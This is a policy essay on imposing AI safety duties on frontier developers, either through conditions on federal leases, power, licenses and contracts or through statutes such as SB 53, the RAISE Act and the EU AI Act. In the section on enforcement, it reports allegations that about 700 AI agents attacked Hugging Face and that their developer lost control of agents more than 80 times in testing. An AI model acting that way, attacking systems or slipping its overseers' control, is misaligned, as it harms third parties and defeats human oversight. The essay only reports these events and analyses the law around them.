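# Conditional government benefits and direct regulation as ways to impose AI safety duties

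## Two ways to impose a duty: a law for everyone or a term in a bargain

An AI safety duty requires a company that builds AI systems to protect other people from them, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it or by guarding it against theft. Governments can impose such a duty in two ways. Under direct regulation, a statute or rule places the duty on everyone in a class, whether or not they want anything from the government. Under a condition, a company accepts the duty in exchange for a government benefit it could decline. American governments have tried both on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

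California has the best-known example of direct regulation, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages the risks of its models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Critical safety incidents must be reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' memo *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaches. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. These duties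 apply to any company that trains a big enough model and earns enough money, even if it seeks nothing from California. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 is an example of a duty imposed as a condition. Under the order, the federal government planned to lease sites to private companies for AI data centers. A White House fact sheet in the archive of the American Presidency Project listed "contractual obligations" for developers on those sites, including stronger laboratory security. The American Public Power Association's account of the same list adds that evaluations would cover the safety and security risks of models developed there. These obligations would not have applied to a developer that built on private land.

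Conditions on a government benefit can be stricter than direct regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that leaves companies to design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. A lease could impose far stricter duties. The difference is that a developer can avoid all of a lease's duties by turning it down, but must comply with SB 53 even while it lobbies or sues against it.

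### What the government has that a developer wants

A condition on a government benefit can influence an AI developer only as much as the developer values that benefit. The federal government deals with developers in four roles, and it controls a different benefit in each.

As **proprietor**, the federal government owns land. In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced a $100 billion data center project at its former uranium site in Paducah, Kentucky. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists the site's spare transmission capacity, water, fiber connections and room to build. Federal land also helps developers get past growing local opposition to data centers, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). The Army opened nine of its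 sites in November 2026, and its terms are real conditions, though they have nothing to do with AI safety. Udinmwen's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (2026) reports that developers must supply their own power and be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

As a **seller**, the federal government supplies electricity through bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration. Land and power are separate benefits, and a developer may get one without the other. At Paducah, the federal government provides the land, while the private company NextEra will build the generating capacity and a regional cooperative will provide the wholesale power.

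As **licensor**, the government permits what the law otherwise forbids. For AI, the important license is the one for exporting advanced chips, which a developer needs to build or rent data centers in certain countries. No federal license exists for releasing a model. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives the government limited early access to covered frontier models, which are those it designates as having serious cyber capabilities. The order expressly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government's leverage as licensor therefore comes from its control of hardware exports. That leverage is strong because a developer can look for land, power or customers elsewhere, but nobody else can issue an export license.

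The government can set terms as a **buyer**. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). A buyer can ask for safety duties, but it can also ask vendors to drop their own restrictions. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which meant removing any restriction a vendor had added beyond what the law requires.

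### The ladder of instruments

A duty can sit in any of four legal instruments. The higher ones are harder to make and harder to remove.

| Instrument | Who makes it | By what procedure | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the President, or a state's legislature and governor | Votes in the legislature, then a signature or a vote to override a veto | A later legislature; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional; Congress, where it overrides state law |
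| Agency rule | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | Normally public notice, comments, a statement of reasons and a 30-day wait | The agency, normally by the same steps; Congress; a court |
| Executive order | The President | A signature | Any later President, alone; Congress, where the power is its to limit; a court |
| Contract or license term | An agency official, with the company's agreement or on its application | Negotiation, bidding or an application | Both parties by agreement; often the government alone |

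The lower instruments depend on the higher ones. An executive order instructs agencies, but it cannot authorize an agency to lease land if Congress has not. It also does not bind a company by itself. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem point out in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA* that White House budget office memos on how agencies buy AI bind a contractor only once an agency has written them into the contract. A President who wants tenants on federal land to protect their models therefore needs a statute that allows the lease, an order or policy that tells the agency what to ask for, and a clause in the signed lease that imposes the duty on the tenant.

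The last column of the table matters most to anyone who wants a duty to last. The Biden administration finalized a rule on conservation of public lands in May 2024. To repeal it, the next administration had to publish a proposal and take comments. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Proposes to Rescind Public Lands Rule, Restoring Balanced, Multiple-Use Management* announced a 60-day comment period. Bloomberg Government's *Interior Scraps Public Land Rule Impeding Drilling, Mining* (2026) reports that the final repeal came in May 2026, with another 30 days before it took effect. By then the new administration was almost 16 months old. Executive Order 14141 lasted about six months. President Trump revoked it, including its security and evaluation duties, by signing another order in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center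 Infrastructure* (2025) presented the new order as relief from diversity and climate requirements.

Parties can set and change contract terms even faster. OpenAI negotiated an agreement with the Pentagon over a few days in February 2026, announced it on February 27, and was announcing amendments by March 2 after a public backlash. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" and thinks it inadequate for questions as serious as domestic surveillance. Such agreements bind only the parties that signed them, and nobody debates them in public first. Under ordinary federal contracts, the government can also end the deal for its own convenience or direct changes to it. A company cannot end or change a statute, but it knows that no single official can rewrite one.

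### Why the bargain is quick

The main attraction of a condition is speed, which comes partly from a single line of federal law. In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946, section 553 governs how federal agencies make rules. An agency must first publish a notice giving its legal authority and the substance of the proposed rule. It must then let interested people send in written views, consider them, and issue the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Lawyers call this process notice and comment.

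Section 553(a)(2) exempts any matter relating "to public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from all of these requirements. Leases of federal land, sales of federal power and government purchases seem to fit this exemption. Export licenses fit less obviously, since a license is permission rather than property or a contract. For those, an agency would probably rely on a different exemption in the same section, for military and foreign affairs functions.

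A lease negotiated with one company would rarely need notice and comment, because it is a deal rather than a rule. The exemption is useful when an agency wants standard terms for every tenant. The agency can then publish the terms and start using them, whereas a regulator placing the same duties on a whole industry would have to propose them and wait. But a bargain can move no faster than the benefit it depends on. The Department of Energy asked for offers at Paducah in November 2025, announced its partners eight months later, and expects construction to finish in 2031.

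People have disputed for decades whether agencies should have this freedom. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, called the exemption "unwise" in *Elimination of Certain Exemptions from the APA Rulemaking Requirements* (1969). It argued that rules about grants and contracts can weigh heavily on private interests, and that when agencies skip public comment, they lose information that affected people would have given them. It asked Congress to repeal the exemption and urged agencies to take comments voluntarily in the meantime. Congress kept the exemption, but many agencies bound themselves to notice and comment, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025).

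Some of those promises are still in force, including one in the regulations of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The current text, eCFR's *Rulemaking* (1979), explicitly covers public property and contracts and allows at least 60 days for comments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a similar policy in 1971 but dropped it on March 3, 2025, with immediate effect. HHS's *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), the notice that ended it, defends the exemption on the grounds that extra procedure costs money and makes it harder for the department to adapt quickly. Anyone drafting standard terms for AI tenants therefore needs to know whether the agency has waived the exemption, and whether the waiver is a regulation or only a policy.

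Congress has also denied some agencies that manage federal land the exemption from notice and comment for rules on public property and contracts. Section 1740 of title 43 of the US Code, in the text on govinfo, requires rules for the public lands and the national forests to follow the ordinary procedure "without regard to section 553(a)(2)". The amendment notes in CounselStack's *Administrative Procedures and Judicial Review* record a provision that denied the Department of Energy the same exemption until Congress removed that provision in 1997. The department owns several of the sites AI companies want, and it can probably set standard lease terms for them without a comment period, which the Bureau of Land Management could not do for its land.

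An agency that skips the comment procedure without a secure exemption can lose more time than it saves. In early 2026, HUD relied on another exception, for "good cause", to issue a rule without first taking comments. The rule, on ending leases for unpaid rent, was due to take effect on March 30. On March 2 a lawsuit challenged HUD's decision to skip comments, and HUD postponed the rule, according to its Federal Register notice.

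Even a valid exemption covers only section 553. Under another part of the same Act, courts can still set aside an exempt rule that is arbitrary or capricious. Goodwin and Salem explain that an agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, and that courts examine how the agency reached its decision because judges are reluctant to probe officials' minds. An agency that adds a model-security clause to its standard lease should be able to produce a record of its reasons. Without public comments, it will have to build that record itself.

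### An invented lease

No agency has signed the following lease. It is an invention, useful because its five duties raise different legal problems, and "the example lease" is a convenient name for it. A federal agency lets a piece of its land to a frontier developer for a 500 MW data center, a little over a quarter of the size of the planned Paducah campus. In return the tenant must:

1. protect the weights of its models to a named security standard;
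2. give government evaluators access to each new model before release;
3. report serious incidents to the government within a fixed time;
4. publish a safety framework and keep to it;
5. refrain from campaigning against AI safety laws.

Model weights are the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs, so a thief who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. The lease names a standard so that an inspector can check compliance. The second duty gives evaluators access to test the model but no power to delay its release.

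California's SB 53 already imposes duties close to the third and fourth on large developers. The lease would let a federal landlord enforce them too, and a tenant that breached them would risk losing its site as well as being fined.

The example lease is simpler than real projects because its tenant trains the models itself. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the Paducah campus. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the government chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for an AI data center, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Neither company is a frontier developer. A promise by such a tenant to protect model weights would do little unless a "flow-down clause" also required the tenant to impose it on the developers that rent its computers.

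The fifth duty is included as an example of a term that should fail. Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, and campaigning against a law is protected speech. This is true even if the developer signs the lease and was free to build elsewhere, and even though the agency could refuse to lease the land to anyone.

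## Deciding whether a condition can do the work of a law

A government can write the same safety duty into a lease or a statute. To choose between them, it has to answer five questions, starting with the one whose answer alone can rule out using a condition.

1. Whom must the duty reach? A condition binds only companies that want the benefit. If the harm could come from any developer, the government needs a law.
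2. How soon must it bind? A lease can impose duties from the day of signing, but the agency needs a site that is ready to let. A statute has to wait for a majority, a signature and a start date.
3. How long must it last? A lease duty runs as long as the lease, unless an official waives it or a later President revokes the policy behind it. A statute is harder to undo.
4. What remedy would work? A landlord can threaten to take back the site. A court can fine a company that breaks a law, and can sometimes order it to change how it operates.
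5. Who has to agree? A condition needs one agency and one company. A law needs a legislature and usually a governor or President, but the company has no veto.

The answers can conflict. The example lease includes a duty to protect model weights to a named standard. A thief will go to whichever capable developer has the weakest security, so the duty ought to cover all of them, which favors a law. But thieves could strike now, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's equivalent names a standard, which favors a lease. A federal agency could reasonably sign the lease while Congress works on the law, as long as everyone understands that the lease doesn't solve the problem, because thieves can still target developers it doesn't cover.

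### Which developers would accept

A developer accepts a conditional benefit if its value to the developer, B, is greater than the cost of complying with the attached duties, C. B is only the benefit's advantage over the developer's next best option. If a federal site is worth $500 million to a company and the best private site is worth $380 million, B is $120 million.

Suppose an agency offers the example lease, without its unlawful fifth duty, to four developers, each of which would have to spend $60 million to comply.

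| Developer | B | C | Gain from signing | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $300m | $60m | $240m | Yes |
| Birch | $120m | $60m | $60m | Yes |
| Cedar | $40m | $60m | –$20m | No |
| Dogwood | $0 | $60m | –$60m | No |

The condition binds two of the four developers. The agency could win over Cedar by dropping duties until C fell below $40 million, but that would weaken the protection. It could instead add something worth more than $20 million, such as a guaranteed power supply, but then the public would be paying for safety. Dogwood already has all the land it needs, so no reduction in the duties would bring it in. If Dogwood is the developer most likely to cause a disaster, the lease does very little to reduce that risk.

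The table also overstates how well the condition works, because it gives developers equal costs. A developer that already guards its weights well might need to spend only $10 million more to comply, while one that has neglected security might need to spend $150 million. If both are offered a benefit worth $120 million, the first will accept the condition and the second will build elsewhere. A condition therefore tends to attract the companies that need it least. This problem shrinks as B grows, since both developers would accept the condition for $300 million. Export licenses are promising because they have no substitute, which makes B large.

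A tenant may also sign and then not comply. Once it has built its data center, it compares C with its expected loss from eviction, which is the loss eviction would cause multiplied by the chance that the agency would catch and evict it. Suppose eviction would cost the tenant $1 billion. If it puts the chance at 3%, its expected loss is $30 million, less than C, so it saves money by cheating. At 10%, the expected loss is $100 million, more than C, so it complies. A severe penalty that officials would not dare to use may therefore deter less than a modest one they use routinely.

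### The laws that already bind developers

By December 2026, frontier developers had to plan for at least three sets of statutory duties that apply whether or not a developer accepts a government benefit. Illinois also has a frontier law. In the table, "operations" means the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | European Union: AI Act |
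|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500m that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Document the model; for the heavier tier, also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it |
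| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's memo *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis prepared for the California Legislature shows that legislators also softened SB 53 itself by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and making the risk assessments of internally used models confidential. A developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden false statement, or breaking its own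 framework, according to another analysis for the Legislature.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced the old definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Unlike SB 53, the final act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to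 make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department can therefore add detail later without going back to the legislature.

The EU AI Act has stricter duties. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", and Article 55 then requires evaluations, steps to reduce the risk, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The European Commission enforces these duties. It can fine a provider under Article 101 and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. A developer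 can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, so the Act is a little like a condition, but access to that whole market is a far larger B than any single site.

The example lease's first two duties, on securing model weights and giving evaluators access, would add the most to these statutes. The EU requires "adequate" security but doesn't name a standard, and none of the three laws gives government evaluators routine access to every new model before release.

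### What fines alone can do

A developer that cares only about fines obeys a law when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds C. If C is the $60 million from the invented lease, California would have to prove more than 60 violations of SB 53 before compliance became cheaper, even if detection were certain, because each violation costs at most $1 million. New York would have to prove 21 violations, one at $1 million and 20 at $3 million, for a total of $61 million, while three would have been enough under the fines in its original bill.

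The European fine rises with a developer's worldwide turnover. A developer with a turnover of $5 billion could face a fine of $150 million, so the expected fine exceeds the $60 million cost once the chance of paying it passes 40%. With a turnover of $20 billion, a 10% chance is enough for the expected fine to match that cost.

The $60 million figure is for serious security work, though, and most of what the American statutes require is cheaper. Writing a safety framework or reporting an incident may well cost less than $1 million. The expensive part of SB 53 is keeping the promises in the framework, but companies write their own frameworks, so a developer that finds a promise too expensive can make a cheaper one next time.

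The early record in California fits this worry. OpenAI published its framework in May 2026, committing to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of human control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released three models without publishing the tiers, and that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of at least three breaches. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which did not cover loss of control. This is a nonprofit's accusation, not an enforcement action, but if it is right, OpenAI did the cheap part of what the law required and skipped a more expensive part, which is roughly what one would expect given the size of the fines.

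### Why laws bind more than their fines suggest

Companies usually consider more than the fine when deciding whether to obey a law. Their lawyers turn a new statute into procedures, and customers and investors may ask whether the company follows them. Steptoe's law firm memo *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* warns developers that breaching SB 53 could damage public goodwill as well as bring a fine. Employees also make breaches more likely to be detected, since SB 53 forbids developers to silence staff who report serious dangers or breaches and lets whistleblowers sue if they suffer retaliation. These effects are hard to quantify, and they probably improve compliance more when outsiders can check a duty than when it concerns a company's internal security practices.

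Court orders matter more than fines because a company under an injunction can't just pay the original fine and carry on. An injunction requires a company to do something or stop doing it, and if the company disobeys, a judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose further penalties.

California is seeking such an order without relying on a law written for AI. On November 16, 2026, its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which apply to businesses of every kind. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards.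 It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

In this case, the state can ask for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is even less than the fines per violation in SB 53. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court might instead count the number of people misled, which would produce a much larger figure. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes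 after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether any of this conduct was unlawful.

Private groups can use the same general law. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking only an injunction (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Such groups would normally not have this option under a lease. If a tenant broke its safety duties and the federal landlord chose not to act, the neighbors would have trouble enforcing a contract they had not signed.

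General laws have serious weaknesses of their own because they are enforced late and their requirements are vague. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents. A prosecutor can prove a missed 24-hour reporting deadline far more easily than a public nuisance, and a developer can tell in advance what the deadline requires. This is a reason to write specific duties into a statute or a lease.

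### Congress and the attempts to override state laws

Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute. However, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Much of the argument is about pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan followed it on July 23 with a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored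 by three members from each party. The revised bill would require transparency and independent assessments from developers that spend heavily on AI research, according to the Office of Congressman Obernolte. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and stronger auditing in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

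*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered a stronger measure. Their September draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. A developer could not escape the federal duties by buying private land.

The November elections may have improved the odds of a federal law. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan on day one (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). By his count, the new majority will have at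 most 56 seats. A federal law will still need Republican support, because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

The President has meanwhile tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and made certain federal funding conditional on a state having no "onerous" ones, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. This funding is also a conditional benefit, but it is aimed at states instead of companies. A state can likewise refuse the money if it values its AI law more.

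An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress has passed no frontier AI law that SB 53 could conflict with. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge it. Companies can sue too. xAI asked a federal court to suspend a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. The court refused, and by July 2026 the state was asking an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

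For anyone relying on state law, Congress is a more serious threat than the executive order. An override of state law would not affect the example lease, since its duties come from a federal contract.

### The argument over governing by bargain

The invented example supports Tillipman's objection that contracts bind only those who sign them. Half the developers stayed out, and more careful drafting would not have brought in Dogwood. A government can accept this limit if the duty concerns the benefit itself, such as the physical security of a building on federal land, but the limit is a concern if the duty is meant to protect the public from an entire industry.

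Secrecy is only partly an objection to using conditions in place of laws. OpenAI has not released the full text of its Pentagon agreement or said what kind of contract it is, so, as Tillipman points out, outsiders cannot tell whether its limits are enforceable. But legislators also bargain in private. In 2023 Schumer held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this a consequential mistake. Still, a legislature has to publish the law it passes. An agency could meet most of this objection by publishing its signed leases, which would be easier than opening up the classified tests in the federal government's 2026 framework for frontier models.

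However, publication would not give the public a say, and on this point the case for legislation is stronger. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors released a draft, heard criticism, and seven weeks later introduced a bill that at least one critic thought was much better. Nobody outside the negotiations had a chance to criticize OpenAI's agreement before the company announced it. An agency could give the public some say by choosing to take comments on its standard lease terms.

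David Gantt, a Harvard law student, makes a subtler objection in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026). He argues that private terms reduce the pressure for real legislation, because voters and legislators see a problem that somebody already seems to have dealt with. Gantt is writing about a company that limits the government's use of its AI, which is the reverse of a government setting terms for a company. An elected President is responsible for the terms of a federal lease, so the objection that nobody voted for them is weaker there. Such terms could still reduce the pressure for legislation, but the events of 2026 don't provide much support for this. Contract terms and voluntary federal testing were both in the news, and Congress still produced more ambitious bills as the year went on. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters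 called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Gantt could fairly answer that the contract terms became a public fight, and that a quiet lease might have made everyone complacent.

The usual defense of bargaining is that Congress will not act, so a contract is better than nothing. Gantt replies that false protection is worse than visible danger, because visible danger leads to laws. The example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after investigators exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. Passing a law only after the harm has occurred is tolerable for privacy, but it is a poor way to get a rule against losing control of a dangerous model. The strength of Gantt's reply depends mostly on whether a country could recover from the first serious failure.

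Speed, the best-known argument for conditions, is a weaker argument than it looks. AGORA's *California SB 53* shows that Senator Scott Wiener's bill was introduced on January 7, 2025 and signed on September 29. It took effect three months later. The Department of Energy needed eight months just to choose its partners at Paducah. New York was slower than California, with the RAISE Act taking effect more than 18 months after the first vote. OpenAI and the Pentagon settled their terms in days, but signing a lease quickly achieves little for a data center that will open in 2031, unless the tenant's duties start on signing and cover the models it trains elsewhere in the meantime. A duty that reaches so far beyond the site is harder to defend in court.

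A developer that has agreed to a duty has less reason to fight it in court and a weaker case if it does. xAI, by contrast, sued California over a disclosure law it had not agreed to. But the law stayed in force during the suit, so the state kept the duty in place, though it had legal fees and some uncertainty to deal with. And when the government needs a company's consent, the company can negotiate weaker terms before it signs.

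A better argument for conditions is that an agency can tailor them to each recipient. In a lease, it can set a security standard for one building, down to who may enter the server rooms, and choose a different one for the next tenant. A legislature writing rules for every large developer will tend to use vague words like "adequate" or let companies write their own frameworks. New York's approach narrows this advantage because a regulator with rulemaking power can add the detail and still bind every developer the law covers.

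Congress has not yet imposed AI safety duties, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have, so the remaining claim, that legislatures do not act, is only partly true. A federal agency drafting a lease in December 2026 would do best to focus on duties that none of them has imposed, such as a named standard for protecting model weights and pre-release access for government evaluators. It should also plan for Congress to act during the lease term and state in the contract that the duties continue unless a new federal statute is at least as strict.

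## Attaching duties to federal land and federal power

Like a private landowner, the federal government can refuse to lease its land, so it can also lease it on conditions. However, federal officials can set only the conditions Congress has allowed. Congress gets its power from the Constitution's Property Clause, which lets it dispose of federal property and make "all needful Rules and Regulations" about it. In *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), the Supreme Court called this power over public land "without limitations", although constitutional rights such as free speech still apply. Electricity also counts as property under the clause. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), the Court allowed the government to sell power from a federal dam.

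Terms can also govern what happens outside the property. In the Raker Act of 1913, Congress gave San Francisco land in and around Yosemite National Park for a dam and power lines, on condition that the city not sell the electricity to a private company for resale. The city supplied it through Pacific Gas and Electric anyway, and in 1940 the Supreme Court upheld both the condition and an injunction against the city. A duty to protect models trained on federal land is similar, since it concerns what the tenant produces there. But Congress wrote San Francisco's condition itself, while an agency that wants an AI duty in a lease has to find authority for it in general language that Congress wrote for other uses.

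The most common of these phrases is "the public interest", which is narrower than it sounds. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted the federal energy regulator to ban job discrimination by the companies it oversaw, because its statutes told it to serve the public interest. The Court held that the phrase takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute that contains it. The commission could consider discrimination only where it affected the commission's own work, for example by raising costs that customers would pay. A court might give the government more freedom as a landlord than as a regulator, but a tenant challenging an AI duty would cite this case. The duty therefore needs a link, or nexus, to the purpose of the statute that authorizes the lease.

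### What the leasing statutes allow

The link is easy to make for military land. Section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Army, Navy and Air Force lease land they don't currently need, on terms that the service's secretary considers will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. A lease longer than five years requires a finding that the longer term serves one of those aims. A duty to keep model weights away from rival militaries promotes national defense in the ordinary sense, as does a duty to evaluate models for dangerous cyber abilities. The example lease's duty to publish a safety framework is harder to describe as defense, and would have to be justified as being in the public interest.

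*Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) traces the Energy Department's leasing power to the Atomic Energy Act and the Department of Energy Organization Act. The second act covers property at sites that the department is closing or reconfiguring, and it allows lease terms that the secretary considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest. The link between AI safety duties and this leasing power is therefore about as strong as it is for the military. The department is also responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and has long guarded dangerous technical information.

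The two landlords differ more on rent. A military lease must bring in at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. Under the Organization Act, the Energy Department can accept less. It can therefore lower the rent in exchange for safety duties, which the Army can do only if an appraiser agrees that the duties lower the value of the lease. The more a landlord charges in rent, the less reason a developer has to accept the duties. Birch, one of the four invented developers in the previous section, valued the federal site at $120 million more than its best alternative and needed $60 million to comply with the duties. If the landlord raised the rent by $70 million, Birch's benefit would fall to $50 million, less than the cost of the duties, and it would build elsewhere.

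The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 (FLPMA), which governs the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), is a much weaker basis for AI duties. It gives the bureau two instruments, rights-of-way and leases. A right-of-way lets a company use public land for facilities such as pipelines, power lines and generating plants. Every right-of-way must include terms that limit damage to scenery and wildlife habitat and require compliance with air and water standards. The bureau can add terms to protect federal property, "lives and property", and the public interest in the land and its surroundings. A lease under section 302 covers other uses, including industrial and commercial ones, on terms consistent with the Act.

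A court would probably read FLPMA's provision on protecting lives and property as concerning the land and the people near it, because the neighboring provisions do. Requirements for fire safety and security guards are easy to justify under FLPMA. A duty to test models for cyberattack abilities would arguably protect lives and property too, but it would not be easy to justify, because the models will run mostly on computers in other states.

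### Executive Order 14141, clause by clause

President Biden's order of January 14, 2025, was the most detailed federal attempt to put AI safety duties into leases. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* in the Federal Register (2025), reflects the differences between the leasing statutes. Section 4(a) required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites where a private company could have a "frontier AI data center" operating by the end of 2027. Section 4(b) required the Interior Department to find BLM land for the clean power plants that would supply them. Section 4(d) then required each department to determine whether it had legal authority to lease each site.

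The order covered frontier AI data centers, defined as those that could be used to develop a model roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art. It had no revenue threshold like California's, and any private company could bid for a site. If a qualified consortium of small or medium-sized organizations applied, the departments were to pick at least one, as far as they judged that this served national security or the public interest. The owner of a data center did not have to operate it, and either the owner or the operator could bring in subcontractors.

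Bidders had to describe the training they planned and propose security measures, including rules on which staff could access which materials. The departments would then judge them on 16 criteria. One was safety and security measures, and others included financing, water use and experience with permits. The order did not assign weights to the criteria.

Section 4(h) listed ten terms for the leases themselves.

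| Clause | What the lease had to require | How specific it was |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Timetable | Start building by January 1, 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027 | Exact dates, but only as targets |
| (ii) Clean power | Obtain enough new clean generation to match the site's use hour by hour | Measurable |
| (iii) Costs | Pay every cost, including fair market rent and new transmission lines | Measurable |
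| (iv) Security | Follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards for all property at the site, including model weights | Standards to come from the Commerce Department |
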